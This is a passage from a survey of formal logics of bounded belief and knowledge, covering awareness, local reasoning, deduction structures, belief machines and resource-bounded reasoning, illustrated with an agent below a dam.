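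Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, give an example where Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge goes wrong. Two geometry students must say whether an angle is 30 degrees. Both implicitly know the relevant theorems, but one is not aware of the theorem about exterior angles, and so never considers an intermediate result that the proof needs. Both students have read the question, so both are aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees". Under the definition, both explicitly know that the sentence is true, although one of them cannot derive it.

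Kubono and Tojo treat worlds as indistinguishable to an agent if they differ only in matters the agent is unaware of. The second student cannot distinguish the actual world from one in which the intermediate result is false. Through ordinary ignorance, the student also cannot distinguish that world from a third, in which the angle is not 30 degrees. An agent explicitly knows something only if it is true in every world the agent can reach through such steps, so the student does not explicitly know the answer. But Kubono and Tojo define awareness by vocabulary, so someone who explicitly knows both premises about the dam still has to know the conclusion. They set aside cases like the chess player who knows all the rules and overlooks a checkmate.

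The main defence of the awareness set is that it can represent many different limits, and that sometimes nobody needs to know which one applies. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) imagine Alice wondering whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice does not know or care which algorithm Eve uses. She can consider worlds in which Eve is aware of the message's content and worlds in which she is not, and assign probabilities to them. This defence is good if the aim is to describe what an agent believes, but much weaker if the aim is to predict whether the agent below the dam will notice the danger as the water rises, because the modeller has to decide that in advance and write it into the set.

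Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, raises two objections that no choice of meaning for "aware" entirely removes. The first is that a mathematician can believe the axioms of arithmetic and fully understand a theorem while still trying to find out whether it is true. If understanding is awareness, she already believes the theorem. One could reply that she is not "aware" of it in the sense of being able to compute its truth, but then "awareness" just means whatever she lacks. The second is that implicit belief need not follow from explicit belief. If the price of fish has risen in every world the agent considers possible, the agent implicitly believes that it has risen, even if this follows from nothing the agent explicitly believes.

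One way to restore the connection is to start with explicit beliefs and derive awareness and implicit belief from them. Lorini and Song's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (2022) gives each agent a belief base, the set of sentences it explicitly believes. The agent is aware of a sentence if every atomic sentence in that sentence occurs somewhere in the base. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all the states of a shared background in which the whole base is true. If the base contains just the two premises about the dam, the agent is aware of "the dam will break" and implicitly believes it, but does not explicitly believe it. This answers Reichgelt's complaint and the mathematician's case, since awareness and implicit belief together no longer amount to explicit belief.

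It also explains where the awareness set comes from. A small drawback is that an agent that merely wonders whether the dam will break must have some sentence about the dam breaking in its base, even if only the tautology that it will or will not break. The base itself is also still a list of sentences. Lorini and Song add an operation that puts a new sentence into one agent's base, but an agent that reasons also needs a way to choose which sentences to add.

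### Several frames of mind

Awareness sets handle contradictory beliefs badly. If an agent considers at least one world possible, all its explicit beliefs are true there, so they cannot conflict. If it considers no world possible, it implicitly believes everything, and so explicitly believes every sentence it is aware of. Giordani gives the example of Gottlob Frege, who believed his axiom Basic Law V, which turned out to be contradictory. Frege surely understood the axiom's denial too, so the logic implies that he believed it, but he did not.

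Fagin and Halpern's third logic, local reasoning, treats an agent as a society of minds whose members may disagree. The model has several sets of worlds that the agent considers possible, one for each frame of mind, instead of a single set. The agent believes a sentence if it is true in every world of at least one set. This fits Cherniak's account of memory, in which the agent learned about the dam from an engineer's report and about the rain while looking for its umbrella.

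| World | In the umbrella frame? | In the report frame? |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining and the dam will break | yes | yes |
| It is raining and the dam will hold | yes | no |
| It is not raining and the dam will break | no | yes |
| It is not raining and the dam will hold | no | yes |

It is raining in every world of the umbrella frame, and "if it rains, the dam will break" is true in every world of the report frame, so the agent believes both. But each frame also contains a world in which the dam holds, so the agent does not believe that the dam will break. If it kept only the worlds that the two frames share, only the top row would remain, and it would believe that the dam will break. The agent misses this conclusion because it has never combined the two beliefs that imply it. Of the explanations so far, this is the closest to how people actually miss such conclusions.

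Contradictory beliefs are just as easy to represent. Suppose one of an agent's frames contains only worlds in which the dam breaks, and another contains only worlds in which it holds. The agent then believes that the dam will break and also believes that it will not. It does not believe "the dam will break and it will not", because no world makes that true and neither frame is empty. Fagin and colleagues compare physicists who work with both quantum theory and general relativity while suspecting that the two are incompatible. But Frege's problem remains, because his axiom contradicts itself. He could believe it only if one of his frames were empty, and he would then believe every sentence.

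Local reasoning explains only failures to combine beliefs. Each frame is an ordinary set of possible worlds, so within a frame the agent is as omniscient as Hintikka's. It believes every tautology and every consequence of any single belief, so Hoek's Joe must again believe there are 156 eggs in the box. The agent below the dam can miss the conclusion only while it holds the premises as separate beliefs. If it believes "it is raining, and if it rains the dam will break" as one sentence, it also believes that the dam will break.

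A special case is the narrow-minded agent, which in each frame of mind thinks that this is the only one it has. It believes that its beliefs are consistent and that it reasons perfectly, even when neither is true. To model agents that can notice their contradictions, Fagin and colleagues suggest combining frames of mind with awareness and time, and adding the rule that an agent aware of holding two contradictory beliefs no longer holds both at the next moment. This resembles Cherniak's condition that a believer removes some of its contradictions, except that here the agent removes the ones it is aware of.

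### When the list does all the work

Halpern and Pucella compare awareness with three other approaches. The simplest lists what the agent believes. In algorithmic knowledge, the agent knows the sentences for which its algorithm returns "yes". The third approach uses impossible worlds, where any set of sentences can be true, so p and q may both be true while "p and q" is false. An agent can consider such a world possible, but logicians ignore it when they determine which sentences are valid. Levesque's incoherent situations are a mild kind of impossible world, since they still obey rules for "and", "or" and "not".

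Without further restrictions, for any finite set F of sentences and any consistent description of the actual world, each of the four approaches has a model in which the description is true and the agent believes exactly the sentences in F. Halpern and Pucella credit this theorem to earlier work, including the 1995 textbook.

The proof for awareness uses a single actual world and an agent that considers no world possible, so the agent implicitly believes every sentence. If its awareness set is F, its explicit beliefs are exactly the sentences in F. In the other cases, the modeller can list F, use an algorithm that returns "yes" for exactly the sentences in F, or have the agent consider one impossible world in which exactly those sentences are true.

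This proof does not depend on the possible worlds. F might contain the two premises about the dam without the conclusion, a conjunction without its parts, or a sentence and its negation. These logics therefore have no laws of explicit belief beyond those of propositional logic, with "the agent believes p" treated as an atomic sentence. An unrestricted awareness logic easily avoids omniscience, but it also allows an agent that never makes any inference.

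Once the agent must consider at least one possible world, the approaches no longer allow the same beliefs. Lists and algorithms are unaffected because they do not depend on worlds. With awareness, all the agent's explicit beliefs must be true together in some world, so it can believe the two premises about the dam but cannot also believe that the dam will hold. The same restriction applies with impossible worlds if at least one of the worlds the agent considers is possible, along with extra constraints on beliefs about beliefs. But if all the worlds it considers may be impossible, it can still believe anything.

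This matters for probabilities, which have to be spread over at least one world. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Suppose Alice has not worked out whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime. It is prime in every possible world, so the probability that it is prime is 1. An awareness set can stop Alice from believing that the probability is 1, but it cannot change the probability to ½, because it filters sentences and leaves the worlds as they are. For the same reason, equivalent sentences always have equal probabilities, and Alice cannot even believe that their probabilities differ. Halpern and Pucella see no problem here if the probabilities are objective. But if they are meant to describe Alice's own uncertainty, they are the probabilities an omniscient agent would have.

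With impossible worlds, Alice can give probability ½ to a world in which the number is prime and ½ to one in which it is not. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation need not add up to 1, since both or neither may be true in an impossible world. The probability of a single sentence need only lie between 0 and 1.

The difficulty with this approach is choosing the impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella propose starting with a rough description of the possibilities and removing the worlds that fail a simple test. If Alice wants to know which of ten numbers are prime, she starts with 1,024 combinations, only one of which is really possible. A quick test can tell her that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. With more effort, she can use a stronger test and remove more worlds, though the modeller still has to supply the tests.

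## Konolige's inference rules and Duc's reasoning steps

An awareness set determines which consequences an agent notices but does not describe how the agent reaches them. The computer scientist Kurt Konolige modelled the reasoning itself. *A Deductive Model of Belief* (Konolige 1983) introduced the approach, which he developed in a thesis the following year and a book in 1986. He had in mind robots that plan their actions. Such a robot stores a list of sentences about its surroundings and derives some, but usually not all, of their consequences.

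Konolige models a believer as a deduction structure, which consists of a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules. The agent believes every sentence that the rules can derive from the base set, in any number of steps, and nothing else. The rules must be sound, meaning that they never lead from truths to a falsehood. A computer must be able to carry them out, and each must take a fixed, finite number of premises. But they may be incomplete, so that some consequences of the base set cannot be derived. If the agent below the dam has the two premises and modus ponens, it believes that the dam will break, but it does not if its only rule is the one from "p and q" to p.

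Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with two chess programs that know the rules of chess. The rules settle whether White can force a win, so the programs conclude that they must know whether White can, and that there is no reason to play. The full paper, which Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985) include in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, describes a more sensible player, whose inference rules work out the consequences of moves only to a limited depth. This player can know the rules of chess and still have a reason to play.

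### Why the rules run to the end

Konolige requires an agent's beliefs to be closed under the agent's own inference rules. Derived beliefs then have the same standing as base beliefs, and a logician can find out what the agent believes by applying its rules directly. Without closure, the logic would need axioms about the program that decides which rule to apply next, including its agendas and unfinished proofs. Working out a single belief would require simulating that program, which Konolige considers highly inefficient.

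Real programs stop reasoning at some point, which is compatible with closure only if the limit is local. A local limit stops each line of reasoning after a certain amount of work, whatever else the agent is thinking about. A global limit caps the total. If the agent below the dam can make only ten inferences altogether, it may use them all to work out where it left its umbrella, so its rules alone no longer determine what it believes. The logic would also have to distinguish base beliefs from those that take effort to reach, which a single belief operator cannot do. Konolige therefore accepts that deduction structures only approximate agents with global limits.

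His book suggests a way to build in a local limit, which *A computational model of belief* (Kaplan and Schubert 2000) describes and criticises. Each sentence has a number that counts how many times modus ponens was used to derive it. Base beliefs have the number 0. If p has the number k and "if p then q" has the number l, then q gets k + l + 1, and the agent can infer q only if this total is at most a fixed n. Suppose n is 2, and the agent's base set contains "it is raining" and three conditionals that lead from rain to a flood.

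| Sentence | Conditional used | Count | Believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | none | 0 | yes |
| The river will rise | if it rains, the river will rise | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | yes |
| The dam will break | if the river rises, the dam will break | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | yes |
| The valley will flood | if the dam breaks, the valley will flood | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | no |

The agent believes that the dam will break but not that the valley will flood. It can use modus ponens without following every chain to its end, which avoids Hoek's problem with chains of easy steps. But the choice of n is arbitrary, as Hoek complained such lines tend to be. Kaplan and Schubert object that the number is part of the sentence the agent believes, and that no ordinary reading of that sentence makes the rule sound. One could invent a special reading for the agent's sentences, but then it would be unclear which beliefs we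 were attributing to the agent.

The counter also does not help with the original dam example, which requires only one use of modus ponens. The agent never draws the conclusion if n is 0 and always draws it if n is 1 or more. A deduction structure cannot represent an agent that has the rule but sometimes fails to use it, and Cherniak considered this the ordinary case.

### Beliefs about other believers

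Deduction structures are better suited to beliefs about beliefs, because one agent can have a model of another's rules. Konolige calls an agent's beliefs and rules, as another agent sees them, a "view", and views can be nested to any depth. Suppose Sue knows that John, who lives below the dam, believes both premises. If she thinks he uses modus ponens, she can infer that he believes the dam will break, and she will expect him to leave. If she thinks he does not, she has reason to telephone and warn him. Her model may be wrong, since the logic represents John's actual rules separately.

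Konolige applies this to an old puzzle. A king paints a white spot on the forehead of each of three wise men, who know that every spot is either black or white. He tells them that at least one is white. Each man can see the others' spots but not his own. The first man says he does not know his colour, and so does the second. The third then works out that his own spot is white. If it were black, the second man would have known that his was white, because the first man would have known his own colour if he had seen two black spots. In Konolige's version, the third man thinks the second is not so wise. Perhaps the second lacks a rule for working out what the first would have said. The second man's answer is then no evidence about the third man's spot, so the third man cannot tell its colour.

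Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, proved a correspondence between his deduction model and possible-worlds models. The standard logic is the special case of the deduction model in which the rules in every view are complete and the nesting has no limit. Hintikka's agents reason perfectly, assume that everyone else does too, and assume that others assume the same, without end.

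### Must beliefs be sentences?

Levesque's complaint that a list can contain "a or b" without "b or a" applies here too, unless the agent has a rule for deriving one from the other. The modeller can add that rule, but has to think of every such trivial variation.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker raised a more basic objection to treating beliefs as stored sentences. The important question is whether information is available when the agent needs it, and storage is a poor guide to that. A stored sentence may take a long search to find, while people can immediately answer some questions they have never considered. Kaplan and Schubert's example is whether Copenhagen is north of Rome. Most people who can answer will say they have known it for a long time, but if asked whether 97 is prime, they are more likely to say that they worked it out. Konolige can reply that his agents believe derived sentences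 as well as stored ones. But he counts a derived sentence as a belief however long the derivation is, so he would have to treat the two questions alike unless the agent's rules happened to distinguish them.

Kaplan and Schubert meet both objections by letting almost any computation replace the rules. Their "belief machine" has a function TELL, which gives it a new sentence, and a function ASK, which answers a question "yes" or "no" in finite time. The agent believes whatever gets a "yes". The machine may store information as maps or diagrams instead of sentences. One of their examples breaks sentences into clauses and checks whether stored clauses cover the question, much as Levesque's fast test does. It treats "a or b" and "b or a" alike, and it doesn't reach the conclusion about the dam.

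A machine can also drop beliefs. It may stop believing that the dam will break when told that the dam will hold, whereas new information in Konolige's model only adds to the base set. Konolige's limits on rules also matter, because Kaplan and Schubert construct a machine whose beliefs no finite set of his rules can reproduce, although an infinite set could.

Their main interest is in when one agent can predict another's beliefs by simulation. An observer who knows some of Mary's beliefs gives them to a fresh copy of the machine and asks it a question. If the answer is "yes", the observer concludes that Mary believes the sentence. Kaplan and Schubert prove that this is sound under three conditions:

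- Telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
- Some finite list of compatible sentences would produce any set of beliefs the machine can have.
- The order of compatible sentences makes no difference.

An agent with a depth limit violates the first condition. Suppose Mary has used both of her permitted steps to conclude that the dam will break, so she cannot infer the flood. An observer who enters "the dam will break" as a new fact restarts the step count at 0 and wrongly predicts that she expects a flood.

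The belief machine covers only what an agent infers automatically. If someone works out by reflection that 97 is prime, the result goes into the machine as a new belief. The reflection itself happens outside the machine, and it may be the part that matters for the agent below the dam.

### Knowledge after some thought

In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* (1997), Ho Ngoc Duc builds his logic around reflection. He argues that it is a mistake to look for a weaker set of closure rules, because however simple a rule is, some agent will at some moment know the premises and not the conclusion. But if we drop all the rules, we can no longer infer anything about what an agent knows from the rest of its knowledge, so we face a dilemma between omniscience and ignorance. A compromise that keeps some rules describes agents who always think in one fixed pattern, and Duc doubts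 that any exist.

His way out is to treat a law of logic as something an agent can use, not as a fact it must always have in mind. He writes about knowledge but holds that the main arguments apply to belief too. In his notation, KA means that the agent explicitly knows A. ⟨F⟩A means that A is true after some course of thought, which consists of one or more reasoning steps, and [F]A means that A is true after every course of thought. The central axiom is:

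K A ∧ K(A → B) → ⟨F⟩K B

An agent who knows A, and knows that A implies B, can come to know B by thinking. Without the ⟨F⟩, which means "after some thought", this would be closure under modus ponens. Other axioms let the agent come to know by thinking any instance of three simple logical principles, from which all propositional tautologies follow by modus ponens.

Longer reasoning also requires the agent to remember its premises. Duc therefore adds a persistence axiom, KA → [F]KA, by which the agent keeps its knowledge however long it thinks. He restricts the axiom to sentences built up with "and", "or" and K from sentences that do not mention knowledge. Without this restriction, the axiom would fail for an agent that knows that it does not know whether the dam will break, and then finds out by thinking that the dam will break. Its earlier knowledge cannot persist, because what it knew is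 no longer true. For a similar reason, "it is raining" has to refer to a fixed time.

Duc's agents are not omniscient. They need not know any tautology, any consequence of what they know, or any equivalent of a sentence they know. They may even know "A and B" without knowing A. Duc also proves that if A implies B in propositional logic, and neither mentions knowledge, then an agent who knows A can come to know B by thinking. The proof follows the steps of an ordinary logical proof. The agent can come to know each axiom it needs, persistence keeps the earlier lines available, and the central axiom justifies each use of modus ponens.

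In the dam example, the agent knows that it is raining and that if it rains the dam will break. It does not follow that it knows the dam will break, but it does follow that it can come to know this. Duc's own example starts from a single piece of knowledge, "A and (if A then B)", and ends with "A and B". With A as "it is raining" and B as "the dam will break", the agent takes three steps:

1. It splits the conjunction, and now knows "it is raining" and "if it rains, the dam will break" separately.
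2. It applies modus ponens and learns that the dam will break.
3. It joins two things it knows into "it is raining and the dam will break".

The third step depends on persistence, since an agent that forgot about the rain right after using that fact could not complete the derivation. In the standard logic, the agent would know the result from the start. It would also know it from the start in Fagin and Halpern's logic of local reasoning, because an agent there believes everything that follows from any one of its beliefs.

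### Can think, or will think?

Duc's logic can describe an agent that misses the conclusion, and it does better than any of the static logics on the test of ability to reason. But it guarantees only an undemanding form of that ability. ⟨F⟩ sets no limit on the number of steps, so the same formula covers the one-step inference about the dam and a theorem that would take a million years to prove. The axioms also don't require the agent to think. An agent that does no reasoning before the flood arrives satisfies them, as does Cherniak's agent who deduces "p and p" forever, because at every moment each of them could still have worked out the danger. Cherniak's condition, by contrast, is about the inferences an agent would make.

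Strengthening "can" to "will" is difficult. In the step logics of Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues, an agent that knows the premises of a rule at one moment knows the conclusion at the next, so the agent below the dam always sees the danger one step later. Duc objects that such an agent draws every available one-step conclusion at once, which would take unlimited memory and parallel processing.

Contradictory beliefs are another difficulty. Duc's agents know only truths, so their knowledge never conflicts. But if we adapt the logic to belief by dropping the axiom that what is known is true, an agent with contradictory beliefs can derive every sentence. Duc leaves the revision of inconsistent beliefs as an open problem.

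Duc also doesn't say what his formulas mean apart from the axioms, so he could not determine whether the axioms capture every valid sentence about knowledge and thought. Rasmussen (2015) reports in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* that Natasha Alechina and Thomas Ågotnes later provided models that fit Duc's logic exactly, but that these represent knowledge as sets of sentences, not as truth in possible worlds.

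### Adding a clock

Duc's *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge* (2001) addresses the missing limit on thought. An agent knows A "within n units of time" if, when asked about A, it can reliably derive the answer "yes" in at most n units. Knowledge is explicit when n is 0, because the agent can act on it at once. It is implicit when some n exists but nobody knows how large it is. The agent below the dam may escape if it can derive the answer within a minute, but drown if it needs an hour.

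The word "reliably" also makes the ability more demanding, because the agent must be able to choose the right course of thought in time, and it is not enough that one exists. This is close to the first of Cherniak's two abilities, and the agent who can only deduce "p and p" does not have it. Duc adds that agents can often estimate from the form of a problem how long it will take to solve. But the definition still begins with "when asked", so it does not determine whether the agent will ask itself about the dam.

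Duc calls this "algorithmic knowledge", a name that Halpern, Moses and Vardi had already used in 1994 for the approach mentioned earlier, in which an agent knows whatever its algorithm returns "yes" for. They regard such knowledge as a kind of explicit knowledge. Duc objects that an agent may have to act before its algorithm finishes, when the knowledge is not yet available to it. He also points out that they allow so many algorithms that no informative law about knowledge holds for all of them. The equal-expressiveness theorem showed the same weakness in unrestricted awareness. Duc's logic does have informative laws, because he builds in assumptions about what rational agents can do with enough time.

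### The price of a step

A single operator for "some course of thought" does not show which steps the agent took, so Rasmussen replaces it with a separate operator for each inference rule, labelled with the time the rule takes. In his example, Mary sees that it is raining and knows that she should wear a rain jacket if it is, so she needs one use of modus ponens to conclude that she should wear one. If she instead started from "it is not the case that it is not raining", she would first have to remove the double negation, and the logic would record both steps, their order and the time each takes. Like Konolige's, this logic can also describe agents who have some rules and lack others, whereas in Duc's every agent can eventually use all of propositional logic.

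Rasmussen's axiom for modus ponens needs a repair, though, because it carries over everything else that was true before the step, with no restriction like Duc's. If an agent who did not know that the dam would break infers this by modus ponens, the earlier lack of knowledge carries over too, so the agent then both knows and does not know that the dam will break. Carrying over only the kinds of sentences that Duc allows to persist would solve the problem.

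The costs in Rasmussen's logic are also only labels, because no axiom compares them with the agent's resources, and he leaves a semantics based on worlds for later work. Anthia Solaki, who took up the problem in her thesis, *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (2017), supplies both the comparison and the semantics in *The Effort of Reasoning* (2022). Her agents have a limited capacity, such as time or memory, and can consider impossible worlds. The agent below the dam might start with a world in which both premises are true but "the dam will break" is not. Using modus ponens adds the conclusion to that world and subtracts the cost of the rule from the agent's capacity. The agent cannot take a step whose cost exceeds its remaining capacity. Impossible worlds need not be either arbitrary or closed under a rule, since the agent's own reasoning improves them one step at a time.

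Effort can take forms other than inference. *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2026) extends the levels of effort described earlier to beliefs about one's own beliefs. Its agents can introspect fully, and computing their beliefs at a given level remains manageable, whereas Duc treats introspection as a further act of thought.

In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) assign costs to evidence instead. In one example, a robot explores a network of places, where each journey uses battery power and each place gives some information about the whole. Their logic expresses which claims the robot can find evidence for on a given budget. The costs need not be numbers. In a database, the cost of a piece of information may be a security clearance.

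Inference, however, costs nothing in these models, because Majer and colleagues assume that a budget sufficient for some evidence is also sufficient for any weaker claim that the evidence supports. Suppose it costs the agent below the dam three units to read the engineer's report and one to look out of the window. Four units then cover the evidence for both premises and also the conclusion that the dam will break, with no charge for combining the premises. Majer and colleagues allow tautologies to cost something, and mention hard mathematical proofs as a reason. But all tautologies are true in the same states, so in their models "it is raining or it is not raining" costs as much as a tautology that is hard to prove.
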